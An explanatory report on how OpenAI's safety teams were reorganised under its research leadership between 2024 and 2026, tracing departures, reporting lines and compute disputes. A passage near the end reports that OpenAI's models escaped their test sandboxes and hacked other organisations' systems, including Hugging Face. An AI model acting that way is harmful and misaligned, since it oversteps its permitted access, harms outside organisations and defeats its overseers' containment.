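# How OpenAI's safety teams came under its research leadership, 2024 to 2026

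## OpenAI's safety teams and the departures of 2024

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, employs some people to build AI models and others to check whether those models are safe. In early 2024 the safety staff worked in several teams with separate heads, most of whom had left by the end of the year. In March 2026 the company moved its safety organisation from the direct oversight of its chief executive, Sam Altman, into the research division, which builds the models. In July 2026 it placed that organisation under a vice president of research and safety. How these moves affect safety work depends partly on what the safety staff do each day and partly on what a boss can do to help or hinder them.

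### Five kinds of work

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is a poor and unpredictable product. OpenAI divides the work of making it useful and safe roughly as follows. The example tasks come from the company's job advertisements.

- Alignment research is research on making models pursue what their developers and users intend, including models whose work people will find hard to judge. One task in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* is to train a model to be calibrated about its own correctness. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence, about ninety of them are right.
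- Safety Systems is the organisation that builds and tests safeguards for OpenAI's models. Its staff run evaluations, do red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and take part in decisions about release. A programme manager there, according to OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety*, keeps track of the risks for each launch and what the company is doing about each one, from early planning until the review afterwards.
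- Model policy is the work of deciding how a model should respond in sensitive situations and turning that into training and tests. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question about a pathogen. Someone in the job that OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* describes has to say where legitimate science ends, and sort requests into categories that engineers can train and test a model on.
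- Preparedness is the work of testing whether a model could cause catastrophic harm and setting the safeguards it would then need. A typical task from OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* is to go through the mistakes of an automated filter for, say, biological or hacking requests, and measure how often it blocks honest users and how often it lets a dangerous request through.
- Post-training is the training after a model's initial learning from text, which shapes its behaviour and much of its usefulness. The team prepares models for ChatGPT and for outside developers. Safety is among its aims, but the first duty in OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* is research to improve capability and performance. A more routine task is to build the evaluations that track whether a model is improving.

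The post-training team does much of the training that makes models follow safety policies, although nobody would call it a safety team. A policy on pathogen questions, for example, does very little until a model is trained to follow it. The safety staff therefore depend on the people who build the models, however the company is organised.

OpenAI previously divided its safety work among three teams. Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who ran the Preparedness team, explained the division in a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*. Safety Systems dealt with people using OpenAI's models to do harm, Superalignment with AIs that might themselves harm people, and Preparedness with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in 2023 in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, whose list of questions included what an attacker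 could do with a stolen copy of a model.

### What a reporting line controls

A reporting line is the chain of managers between an employee and the chief executive. These managers decide which problems a team works on, how many people it can hire, and whether to move any of them to other work.

They also influence how much compute the team gets, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run models. For a research team this matters about as much as money. Studying how a safety technique behaves in a large model requires running one, and the people building the next product want the same chips.

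In its advertisement for alignment researchers, OpenAI offers a base salary of $295,000 to $500,000, plus equity and performance-related bonuses. The job is "at-will", so the company can end it at any time without showing cause. OpenAI also reserves the right to change pay according to individual performance, which the manager normally judges.

Putting safety teams under the head of research does not have to work against safety. A head of research who takes a worry seriously can find chips and engineers for it faster than an outsider could. The difficulty comes when safety work conflicts with releasing a model. Suppose a tester finds, a week before a launch, that a filter misses one class of dangerous request, and asks for two weeks to fix it. If the tester's managers report up to the head of research, the executive who weighs the request is also responsible for getting the model out. If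 they report up to a separate head of safety, two executives disagree and the chief executive has to choose. Altman is at the top of the chain either way, but the chains differ in how many managers the objection must pass through before it reaches someone with no model to deliver, and in whether one of them dismisses it first.

The capabilities leadership are the executives responsible for making models more powerful and getting them built. At OpenAI, these are chiefly the chief research officer and the chief scientist. Safety staff are independent to the extent that they can assess, object to and delay a model without those executives' consent.

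For much of 2024, Mira Murati led OpenAI's technical organisation as chief technology officer. Meyer reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) that she often had to adjudicate between safety-minded researchers and the more eager commercial staff. This arrangement depended a good deal on who held the job, and jobs like hers kept changing hands in 2024.

### May to August 2024

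Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. They co-led Superalignment, the team OpenAI had set up the year before to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves.

Leike explained his departure on X, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. Fortune (2024) quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He wanted much more of the company's effort to go into security, monitoring, preparedness and alignment. He also wrote that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

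The complaint about compute is the most concrete of these and has some support beyond Leike's word. Someone on the team told TechCrunch that the company often denied the team's requests for compute, according to a running forum post from that week, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 but apparently did not keep that promise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*. Altman answered that he was sad to see Leike go and that OpenAI had more work to do. A longer statement from Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, pointed to what OpenAI had done to raise awareness of the technology's risks and opportunities. The part quoted in CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* does not address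 compute.

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment that same month and moved its remaining members into broader research efforts, as Morris wrote in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (2024). Jakub Pachocki became chief scientist, and John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment research. Schulman had previously worked on building models and had helped create the post-training team.

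Superalignment was short of chips even though one of its two heads, Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist. This suggests that a seat in the capabilities leadership does not guarantee a safety team the chips it needs. The case is not clear-cut, though, because Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in the failed boardroom revolt of November 2023, and his standing in the company can hardly have been normal after that.

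At the end of May, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board and named the experts who would support it. They included Madry as head of Preparedness, Lilian Weng as head of Safety Systems and Schulman as head of alignment science. All three had left those posts by the end of November.

Madry went first, in July, when OpenAI moved him from looking for catastrophic risks in new models to research on making models reason better. The company told staff that he was taking a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one, according to The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry* (Palazzolo, 2024). OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work.

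Preparedness went to two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng. Altman described the change as "part of unifying our safety work" (Kaur and Biswas, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*, 2024). A researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, was to manage much of the team's daily work. Weng, who already ran the safeguards for OpenAI's products, now also shared responsibility for the tests for catastrophic harm. In August she became vice president of research and safety, which combined in one job the two subjects of the company's later argument.

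Schulman left in the same month for Anthropic, a rival company that Leike had already joined. Schulman had led alignment research for about three months and was its third leader to leave since the spring.

The best-known figure for how many other safety staff left comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He told Goldman, for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines roughly as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By late August, he said, about 16 were left. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman names eight who had gone: Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu.

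This estimate calls for some caution because it comes from one former employee, four months after he left. It covers the people who worried about future, much more powerful systems, and leaves out most of the larger group who worked on the safety of current products. Some of the old Superalignment staff had also moved to other teams where, Kokotajlo said, they could continue similar projects. But the list of names makes it unlikely that he was far wrong about the direction.

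Kokotajlo was less sure why people had resigned. He could not speak for all of them and did not think they had coordinated, but he guessed that they were "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI risk, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what they could publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. Readers who agree with Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun, two prominent AI researchers who think the AGI safety community overstates the danger, will find the loss of 14 people who worked on AGI safety less alarming than Kokotajlo did. The departures still matter for the team's independence, because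 with nearly half its members gone, fewer people are left to object.

### September to November 2024

Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, who ran post-training, all resigned on the same day in late September. None of them worked mainly on safety, but they had led the technical organisation, its research division and the team that prepared models for release. Altman wrote to all staff that day to explain who would take over, and Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* includes the full text.

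Mark Chen became senior vice president of research, leading the research organisation in partnership with Pachocki as chief scientist. Six people were to report to Altman:

- Chen and Pachocki, for research;
- Kevin Weil and Srinivas Narayanan, who led the Applied team, which turns models into products;
- Matt Knight, the new chief information security officer;
- Josh Achiam, in the new post of head of mission alignment.

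The "alignment" in Achiam's title refers to the company and its mission. Altman described the job as working across OpenAI to get "all pieces (and culture) right", which is very different from running experiments on models or approving launches.

Nobody on the list ran Safety Systems, Preparedness or alignment research, and Altman did not mention Weng. Her absence alone does not prove that she reported to someone else, because the list also omits the chief financial officer, and Altman seems to have been naming the people whose jobs the resignations affected. The list does show that the two leaders of research each reported directly to him. Altman also named no new chief technology officer, so the post from which Murati had mediated arguments about safety was vacant for the moment. He added that, after a year spent mostly on the non-technical side of the company, he now planned to give most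 of his time to its technical and product work.

Miles Brundage announced his resignation on 23 October, after more than six years at the company. As senior adviser for AGI readiness, he advised the executives and the board. He also led the AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for increasingly capable AI. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme and drove its first several system cards, the documents in which the company describes a model's risks and how it tested for them.

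Brundage gave milder reasons for leaving than Leike had. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted to be less biased and freer to publish. He thought it reasonable for a company to put some limits on what its researchers publish, but the limits had become too much for him. He had also already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. His team had worked on readiness for AGI, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He still encouraged people to work there. Meyer suggests that Brundage may also have left because OpenAI had, over the years, given parts of his responsibilities to more senior hires, and that losing his economics group may have finally prompted him to go. Brundage did not mention this motive.

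OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as Brundage left. The economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, some projects went to Achiam, and the other staff moved to other teams. The individual pieces of work may have survived, but OpenAI lost a group whose head was responsible for telling the board where the company fell short and had no model or safeguard of his own to defend. By the end of November, Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked with Brundage, had also resigned, telling colleagues that she could no longer see a place for herself to do that kind of work.

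Weng's last day was 15 November. OpenAI could not easily dissolve Safety Systems as it had Superalignment, because the department had more than 80 people and launches to review. Johannes Heidecke took over as its head. The Next Web notes that Weng later joined Thinking Machines Lab, a company Murati founded after leaving OpenAI.

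## Who the head of safety reported to, from 2024 to 2026

Heidecke ran Safety Systems for about twenty months, and the job moved further from Altman while he held it. He reported directly to Altman in May 2025 and still did at the start of March 2026. That month Altman put the safety organisation under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In July Chen put it under Mia Glaese, a vice president who almost certainly reports to him, so by the end of that month the head of Safety Systems was probably three levels below Altman.

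Who the head of safety reported to before May 2025 is harder to establish. This matters because Altman's direct oversight could have been either OpenAI's normal way of running safety or an interval of about a year between two periods when research leaders ran it.

### Weng's manager in 2024

OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly who Weng's manager was, so the best clues are job titles. Rafieyan's October 2024 profile in Business Insider, *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*, used the title she had held since August. Chen had the same rank, as vice president of research, until Altman promoted him to senior vice president in a memo in late September (Li, 2024).

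A vice president of research and safety would normally report to the senior vice president who leads research, so Weng probably reported to Chen for her last seven weeks, which would put her two levels below Altman. Before that, she may have reported to McGrew, who ran research until he resigned, or to Murati.

Titles are weak evidence, especially at a company that gave out new ones every few months. Weng's absence from Altman's list of six direct reports fits this reading but adds little support. Two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned, Aaron Holmes gave a rather different impression, writing in The Information that OpenAI's new safety structure appeared to consolidate more power directly under Altman. But Holmes was writing about the end of Superalignment, whose researchers OpenAI had just moved into its research arm, so his remark may not apply to Weng's department.

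### Heidecke under Altman

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. He worked on model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and rule-based rewards (a training method that scores a model's answers against written rules), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. He apparently did not inherit Weng's vice presidency. The Singapore Conference on AI's contributor page *Johannes Heidecke* (April 2025) gives his title only as Head of Safety Systems.

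On 24 March 2025 Altman promoted Chen to chief research officer. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) he wrote that Chen would "push the frontier in capability and safety" and integrate research with product development, so that research turned into products faster. Chen's role evidently included safety without putting him in charge of Safety Systems. When Altman hired Fidji Simo in May to run the company's applications business, he wrote in OpenAI's *Leadership expansion with Fidji Simo* that he would increase his own focus on "Research, Compute, and Safety Systems, which will continue to report directly to me."

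This is the firmest evidence for any part of the reporting line, because the chief executive was describing his own direct reports. The trouble is the word "continue", since Altman did not say when the arrangement had begun. For research the word was accurate, as Chen and Pachocki had reported to him since September 2024. If it was just as accurate for Safety Systems, there are at least three possible starting points:

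- Weng may have reported to Altman all along, despite her absence from his September list.
- The line may have moved when she left in November 2024 and a head with no research title took over from a vice president of research and safety.
- It may have moved around March 2025. Altman was then handing more of the daily business to Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and turning to research and products himself, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025) reported.

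The second seems the most likely, if only because a change of head is a convenient time to change who the head reports to. But Altman may have been writing loosely about three departments at once, and if so, the word "continue" doesn't show when Safety Systems came under him.

That August, The Verge named five executives who were expected to report to Altman: Brockman, Chen, Pachocki, Peter Welinder for consumer hardware, and Heidecke as head of safety. The website TechYes republished the article, and *OpenAI leadership reshuffle* (BrainAI Pro, 2025) summarised it on 22 August. Heidecke and Chen were therefore equals, at least on paper. If Heidecke wanted to hold a model back and Chen did not, neither could overrule the other, and Altman would have to decide.

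It is unclear how closely Altman supervised safety. The Verge described him as directly involved in compute, research and consumer hardware, and did not include safety, though its list may not be complete. He was also co-founding a company to build brain-computer interfaces. He told the journalists, partly as a joke, that whether he could run even one company was "an open question". A direct reporting line to him may therefore have mattered less in practice than it appears to on an organisation chart.

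Some important safety decisions also went through a separate channel. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, that the company had recently consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had led the group for two months, and its leaders were to rotate after one-year terms. The spokesperson said she led all the governance work, including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. Heidecke's reporting line is therefore good evidence of who controlled his department's priorities, but weaker evidence of who could stop a launch.

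### Altman's memo of March 2026

On Tuesday 24 March 2026, a year after Chen's promotion, Altman told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information that he wanted to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". Safety moved into the research organisation under Chen. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that summarised the changes, reported that security moved into the scaling organisation under Brockman.

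Chen, until then Heidecke's equal, was now above him. Heidecke presumably reported directly to Chen, who announced no manager between them until July. If so, Heidecke was now two levels below Altman, and an objection from Safety Systems would first go to Chen, whom Altman had told a year earlier to get research into products faster.

Altman also told staff that OpenAI had finished the initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud. A company at that stage still has to do much of the post-training and safety testing, and then decide whether to release the model. The safety staff therefore changed bosses just as a busy period of work on Spud was likely to begin. This could easily be a coincidence. Altman gave his own workload as the reason, and OpenAI did need more data centres. In the same announcement, he said the company would wind down its Sora video app, which employees had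 complained was using up scarce computing power.

The part of the memo about security helps with the puzzle about Weng. Matt Knight, the chief information security officer, was one of Altman's six direct reports in September 2024 but is not among the five in The Verge's August 2025 list. Yet Altman still directly oversaw security in March 2026, when he gave it up. Either the 2025 list was incomplete or OpenAI changed its plans afterwards. In both cases, a person's absence from a published list of Altman's direct reports is weak evidence of who managed them, so Weng's absence in 2024 is weak evidence too.

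Some of the commentary on the March memo misread Chen's job because of the abbreviation "CRO", which in his case means chief research officer, the title McGrew had before him. In a bank it usually means chief risk officer, the executive responsible for limiting the company's losses. OpenAI also had a chief revenue officer. SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026) called Chen "Chief Risk Officer". Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* gave the title correctly, but then cited critics who had supposedly noted that a CRO "traditionally manages downside exposure".

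The mistake changes the memo's meaning. A safety team might well gain influence by moving under a chief risk officer, who has professional reasons to slow down a doubtful launch, but Chen's first duty was to get better models built.

### Chen's memo of July 2026

In July, Chen wrote in a memo to staff that the safety teams would now report to Glaese. Chen attributed the change to faster training, shorter release cycles and the coordination problems that came with them. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese. Zeff, who saw the memo, reported in Wired that in the same week Heidecke told staff he was leaving.

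Zeff's account does not include Heidecke's reasons for leaving. Zeff wrote that the departure followed a reorganisation, but not that the reorganisation caused it. Heidecke had reported to the chief executive in early March, and if he had stayed in his post, he would have been two levels lower by the end of July. It would not be surprising if he minded. But Chen may equally have changed the reporting lines because he knew that Heidecke was leaving.

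OpenAI has apparently not said publicly who Glaese reports to. AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article, says she reports to Chen but gives no source. She very probably does, because Altman had put safety under Chen four months earlier, Chen wrote the memo that expanded Glaese's role, and she was a vice president in the organisation he led. The main alternative is Pachocki, who led research jointly with Chen in 2024 and may still have done so. That would make little difference to the safety teams' independence, since he is also part of the capabilities leadership and Jain would be the same number of steps from Altman. If Glaese reported directly to Altman, Jain would be only two steps from him, but then it would be odd for Chen to announce the change.

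The press made three mistakes about the July reorganisation, each of which makes it look more novel or more drastic than it was.

The Next Web called Glaese's title "a newly created role", but Weng had held the title of vice president of research and safety in 2024. ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's version, more carefully describes an existing role that OpenAI expanded.

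Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* names Jain as interim head of safety, so the post survived with a new manager above it, although the article's subheading suggested that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the head of safety. The post also has a small formal role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The head of Safety Systems is one of the officers who may propose changes to the rules. The framework does not specify who that person reports to.

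The safety organisation became part of research in March. In July Chen added safety to the job of the executive who already headed alignment, which put a layer of management between himself and Safety Systems. Several outlets dated the merger of safety and research to this later change. The Next Web, for example, described a restructuring "that merges its safety and research teams under a single leader".

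### Jain's position since July

The Next Web reported in July that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke. Zeff reported only that Jain was interim. On 18 August a company spokesperson disputed a report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety" (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

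The statement dropped the word "interim," but that is weak evidence that Jain now had the job permanently. The spokesperson was answering a question about a different team and had no need to mention the terms of Jain's appointment. "Head of safety" is also a loose label rather than the formal title, and The Verge had used it for Heidecke the year before.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced a permanent appointment, or a different head, between then and early December 2026. Jain probably still runs Safety Systems, but it is unclear whether her role is permanent.

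Jain took over while OpenAI was losing senior staff. Agarwal, the first known chair of the Safety Advisory Group, left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam, once head of mission alignment, also left that month, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had gone by mid-August after less than a year. Experienced colleagues can raise a concern with an executive informally, whatever the reporting lines, and Jain had fewer such colleagues than Heidecke did.

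### The reporting line by date

The table counts each manager between the head of Safety Systems and Altman, and Altman himself, as one step.

| Period | Head of Safety Systems | Immediate superior | Steps to Altman | Source | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late September to 15 November 2024 | Lilian Weng | Probably Mark Chen | Probably two | Li; Rafieyan | Weak: an inference from job titles |
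| November 2024 to May 2025 | Johannes Heidecke | Probably Sam Altman | Probably one | OpenAI | Moderate: depends on Altman's word "continue" |
| May 2025 to 24 March 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Sam Altman | One | OpenAI; TechYes; The Information | Strong: Altman's own statement, and press reports that agree with it |
| 24 March to July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Mark Chen | Two | The AI Daily Brief | Strong that safety was under Chen; moderate that Heidecke reported to him directly |
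| July to August 2026 | Saachi Jain, at first as interim | Mia Glaese | Probably three | Zeff; AI Datum Point | Strong for Jain and Glaese; moderate for the step from Glaese to Chen |
| Early December 2026 | Probably Saachi Jain | Probably Mia Glaese | Probably three | The Next Web | Weak: the latest statement about Jain dates from 18 August |

Altman certainly oversaw Safety Systems directly from May 2025 to March 2026, about ten months, and probably did so from Weng's departure onwards, about sixteen months in all. If Weng did report to Chen in 2024, the March 2026 memo restored an earlier arrangement, and critics are wrong to describe it as the end of safety's traditional independence.

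The July 2026 change did more than restore the 2024 arrangement. Weng had been both vice president of research and safety and head of Safety Systems. In July these became separate jobs, with Glaese as vice president and Jain under her as head of Safety Systems, so the person who runs the safety department day to day is probably one step further from Altman than Weng was. How much this matters depends a good deal on Glaese. She came from alignment research and may well press a safety objection on Chen harder than an ordinary research manager would. She can also settle the objection herself, and then Chen and Altman may never hear of it.

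## Where alignment research and model policy were placed

OpenAI put alignment research, Glaese's own field, in the research division in May 2024, when it dissolved Superalignment. That was well before Altman moved the rest of the safety organisation there. Model policy seems to have stayed in Safety Systems, and so outside research, until March 2026. Both take effect mainly through post-training, so who controls that stage matters a good deal to both.

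### Alignment research after Superalignment

OpenAI gave two slightly different accounts of where the Superalignment staff went. On 17 May 2024 it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). That wording suggests the staff were dispersed, but eleven days later a spokesperson told CIO Dive that Schulman had an expanded role as head of alignment science and that the work would be "coordinated within research instead of as a separate effort". Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* describes his title as new. Both accounts could be true if the researchers joined several teams and Schulman coordinated their projects, but it is unclear how many of them he managed.

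The spokesperson told CIO Dive that OpenAI expected its investment in the work to grow, but that would be hard to check. OpenAI had earlier promised 20% of its compute to a single team, Superalignment. By August 2024 Altman was saying that the company would keep 20% of its computing resources for "safety initiatives", as NBC DFW paraphrased him. Training a filter for ChatGPT is arguably a safety initiative, so OpenAI could keep the second promise without giving alignment researchers any more compute. And once those researchers worked in several teams, even a manager would have had difficulty adding up what they received.

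Computing power was scarce for other researchers too. People close to Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, said the leadership rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist (Briefly, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*). An alignment researcher who is refused computing power may therefore be refused it for the same reason as other researchers whose projects have little to do with ChatGPT.

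Schulman did not share Leike's complaint. When he left in August 2024, he wrote that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving for lack of support, and that "company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area." His account deserves some weight because he had run the work and could have said nothing about it. But he had run it for only about three months, and a co-founder leaving on good terms has reasons to be generous. It is also a little odd that OpenAI's head of alignment science went to a competitor to concentrate on alignment, though perhaps his job at OpenAI was mostly management.

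OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly who took over from Schulman or when Glaese became head of alignment. According to Wong in *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*, Glaese held the post by July 2026, when Chen expanded her role. The leadership of alignment research is therefore poorly documented for almost two years.

Her background is in training models to behave well. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, she was the lead author of *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced a chatbot called Sparrow. The team gave Sparrow a list of rules and asked people to judge which answers they preferred and whether an answer broke a rule. The team trained Sparrow on the two kinds of judgement together. When people tried to make Sparrow break its rules, they succeeded 8% of the time.

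Glaese also seems to have managed much more than alignment at OpenAI. Summify's *Mia Glaese*, a short entry on a video-summary site, lists her teams as alignment, human data (the examples and ratings that people produce for training) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A profile by Antoine Buteau lists alignment, human data and capability evaluations, but not Codex. Neither source is strong, but they agree on human data. If Summify is also right about Codex, the head of alignment was already responsible for a major product, including its usefulness, before she took on the safety teams.

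In August 2026, Wired reported that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation, according to Axios. At the same time, it emerged that those models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments in which OpenAI tests them, and hacked other organisations' systems. Axios does not name the teams that moved or their new managers, so this could be the July change still under way or a further one.

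The reorganisation probably did not cause the escapes. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, the month of Chen's memo, and developers had presumably trained those models earlier. The disorder is more likely to have affected the response. After an escape, somebody has to work out why the model did it, design a change to its training and persuade the people running that training to make the change. This work is harder when staff are unsure who their manager will be next month.

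### Was Mission Alignment an alignment team?

Several accounts of OpenAI's safety record also include the closure of Mission Alignment, a team Altman created in September 2024 under Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had broken up the team in recent weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist".

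Journalists disagree about what those seven people did. According to Platformer, the team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ropek (2026) writes in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the team worked on making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", attributing the words to the company. The Next Web called the team Superalignment's successor. Gizmodo wrote only that it "seems to have been", in a timeline whose writer acknowledged that some details might be missing.

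Platformer is probably right. In 2024, Altman described the post in terms of the company and its culture. The words Ropek quotes appear to come from an OpenAI advertisement for researchers on a different team, Alignment. Those researchers run experiments on models, including studies of how alignment changes with the amount of compute and data used in training. Seven people without a large supply of chips could not have done much of that work or replaced Superalignment.

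The closure of Achiam's team is poor evidence about where alignment research went, and the team probably doesn't belong on a list of disbanded alignment teams. OpenAI had a separate head of alignment by July 2026 at the latest, and there is no report that Achiam's team handed its experiments to her. The closure removed a small group that could raise awkward questions about the company's direction. The group is easily mistaken for an alignment research team because Achiam had done technical safety research himself and some of his staff may have continued to do so.

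### Model policy under Vallone and Heidecke

Andrea Vallone founded the model policy research team during her three years at OpenAI. She worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, according to The Decoder. She also helped develop rule-based rewards, a method used in training, according to Aggregoctt's *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*.

In her last year she led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people who showed signs of mental distress or were becoming emotionally dependent on it. She said this question had "almost no established precedents". Some users, including teenagers, had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and several families had sued.

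OpenAI described the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company first defined good and bad responses, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It then measured how often its models fell short and trained GPT-5 to do better. It estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject.

In November 2025 Zeff reported in Wired that Vallone would leave at the end of the year. OpenAI said it was looking for a replacement and that her team, model policy, would meanwhile report directly to Heidecke. This was probably a small change, because model policy was a safety research team and most likely already belonged to Safety Systems. If so, Heidecke was filling in for a manager below him. Heidecke still reported to Altman, so for a few months the team was only two reporting levels below Altman.

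Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, where she reports to Leike. According to Briefly, two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether she saw it that way. They may have meant that the company gave her too few people or too little say over the product, or that nobody knew how to make a chatbot that people enjoy talking to for hours but that never harms lonely users.

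OpenAI does not seem to have named a permanent successor to Vallone. If her team stayed in Safety Systems, it came under Chen in March 2026 with the rest of the safety organisation and under Glaese in July. Model policy and alignment research would then have had the same vice president for the first time since the departures of 2024.

### How much went to post-training

OpenAI's appointments and team moves can give the impression that it handed safety to the people who run post-training. Schulman had co-led the post-training team before he took over alignment, and *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic*, published by SiliconANGLE, lists both jobs among his responsibilities. Glaese's work on human data supplies much of what post-training needs. One team also moved into post-training.

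That team was Model Behavior, about 14 researchers who shaped ChatGPT's personality and worked on problems such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In September 2025 Zeff, then at TechCrunch, reported that Chen had moved it into the post-training team, under Max Schwarzer, to bring its work closer to core model development. Joanne Jang, who had founded Model Behavior, left to start a new group that would design ways for people to work with AI.

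No other safety team is known to have moved to post-training. Safety Systems went to Chen and then to Glaese, alignment research stayed in another part of research, and model policy went temporarily to Heidecke. The Next Web relays a disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, but its account does not place any of that team's work under post-training.

OpenAI consolidated safety under its research leadership, and post-training received only the work on how models behave in conversation, so the claim is wrong as a description of OpenAI's safety organisation. The transfer was still significant because sycophancy can be dangerous. A model that agrees with everything can harm someone with delusions, and Vallone's team was working on a closely related problem at the time.

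### One training stage, two aims

OpenAI trains a model to be useful and safe in the same stage, so two teams cannot do this work in turn, each with its own tests. A manager's place in the organisation therefore matters more than it would if the stages were separate. A common method in this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. RLHF came from alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful enough to sell. The head of OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 did foundational work on it, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company.

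A simplified version of the training goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. One automated scorer, trained on people's preferences, rates how useful each answer is.
3. A second scorer checks each answer against the safety rules.
4. The training system adds the scores, giving the second a certain weight, and adjusts the model so that answers with a high total become more likely.

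Suppose someone asks about growing a dangerous microbe. A detailed answer gets 8 for usefulness and −1 for following the rules, and a polite refusal gets 2 and +1. If the weight on the rules is *w*, the detailed answer totals 8 − *w* and the refusal 2 + *w*. Training favours the detailed answer when *w* is below 3 and the refusal when it is above 3. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the usual kind.)

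Setting *w* very high doesn't solve the problem, because a model generalises from its training. If it learns to refuse anything that resembles the microbe question, it will also refuse the vaccine researcher, who may well switch to a competitor. Setting *w* low makes the product more helpful but also more dangerous. Somebody has to choose the value of *w*, which questions go into the training, and how many chips to use on another attempt if the first result is poor.

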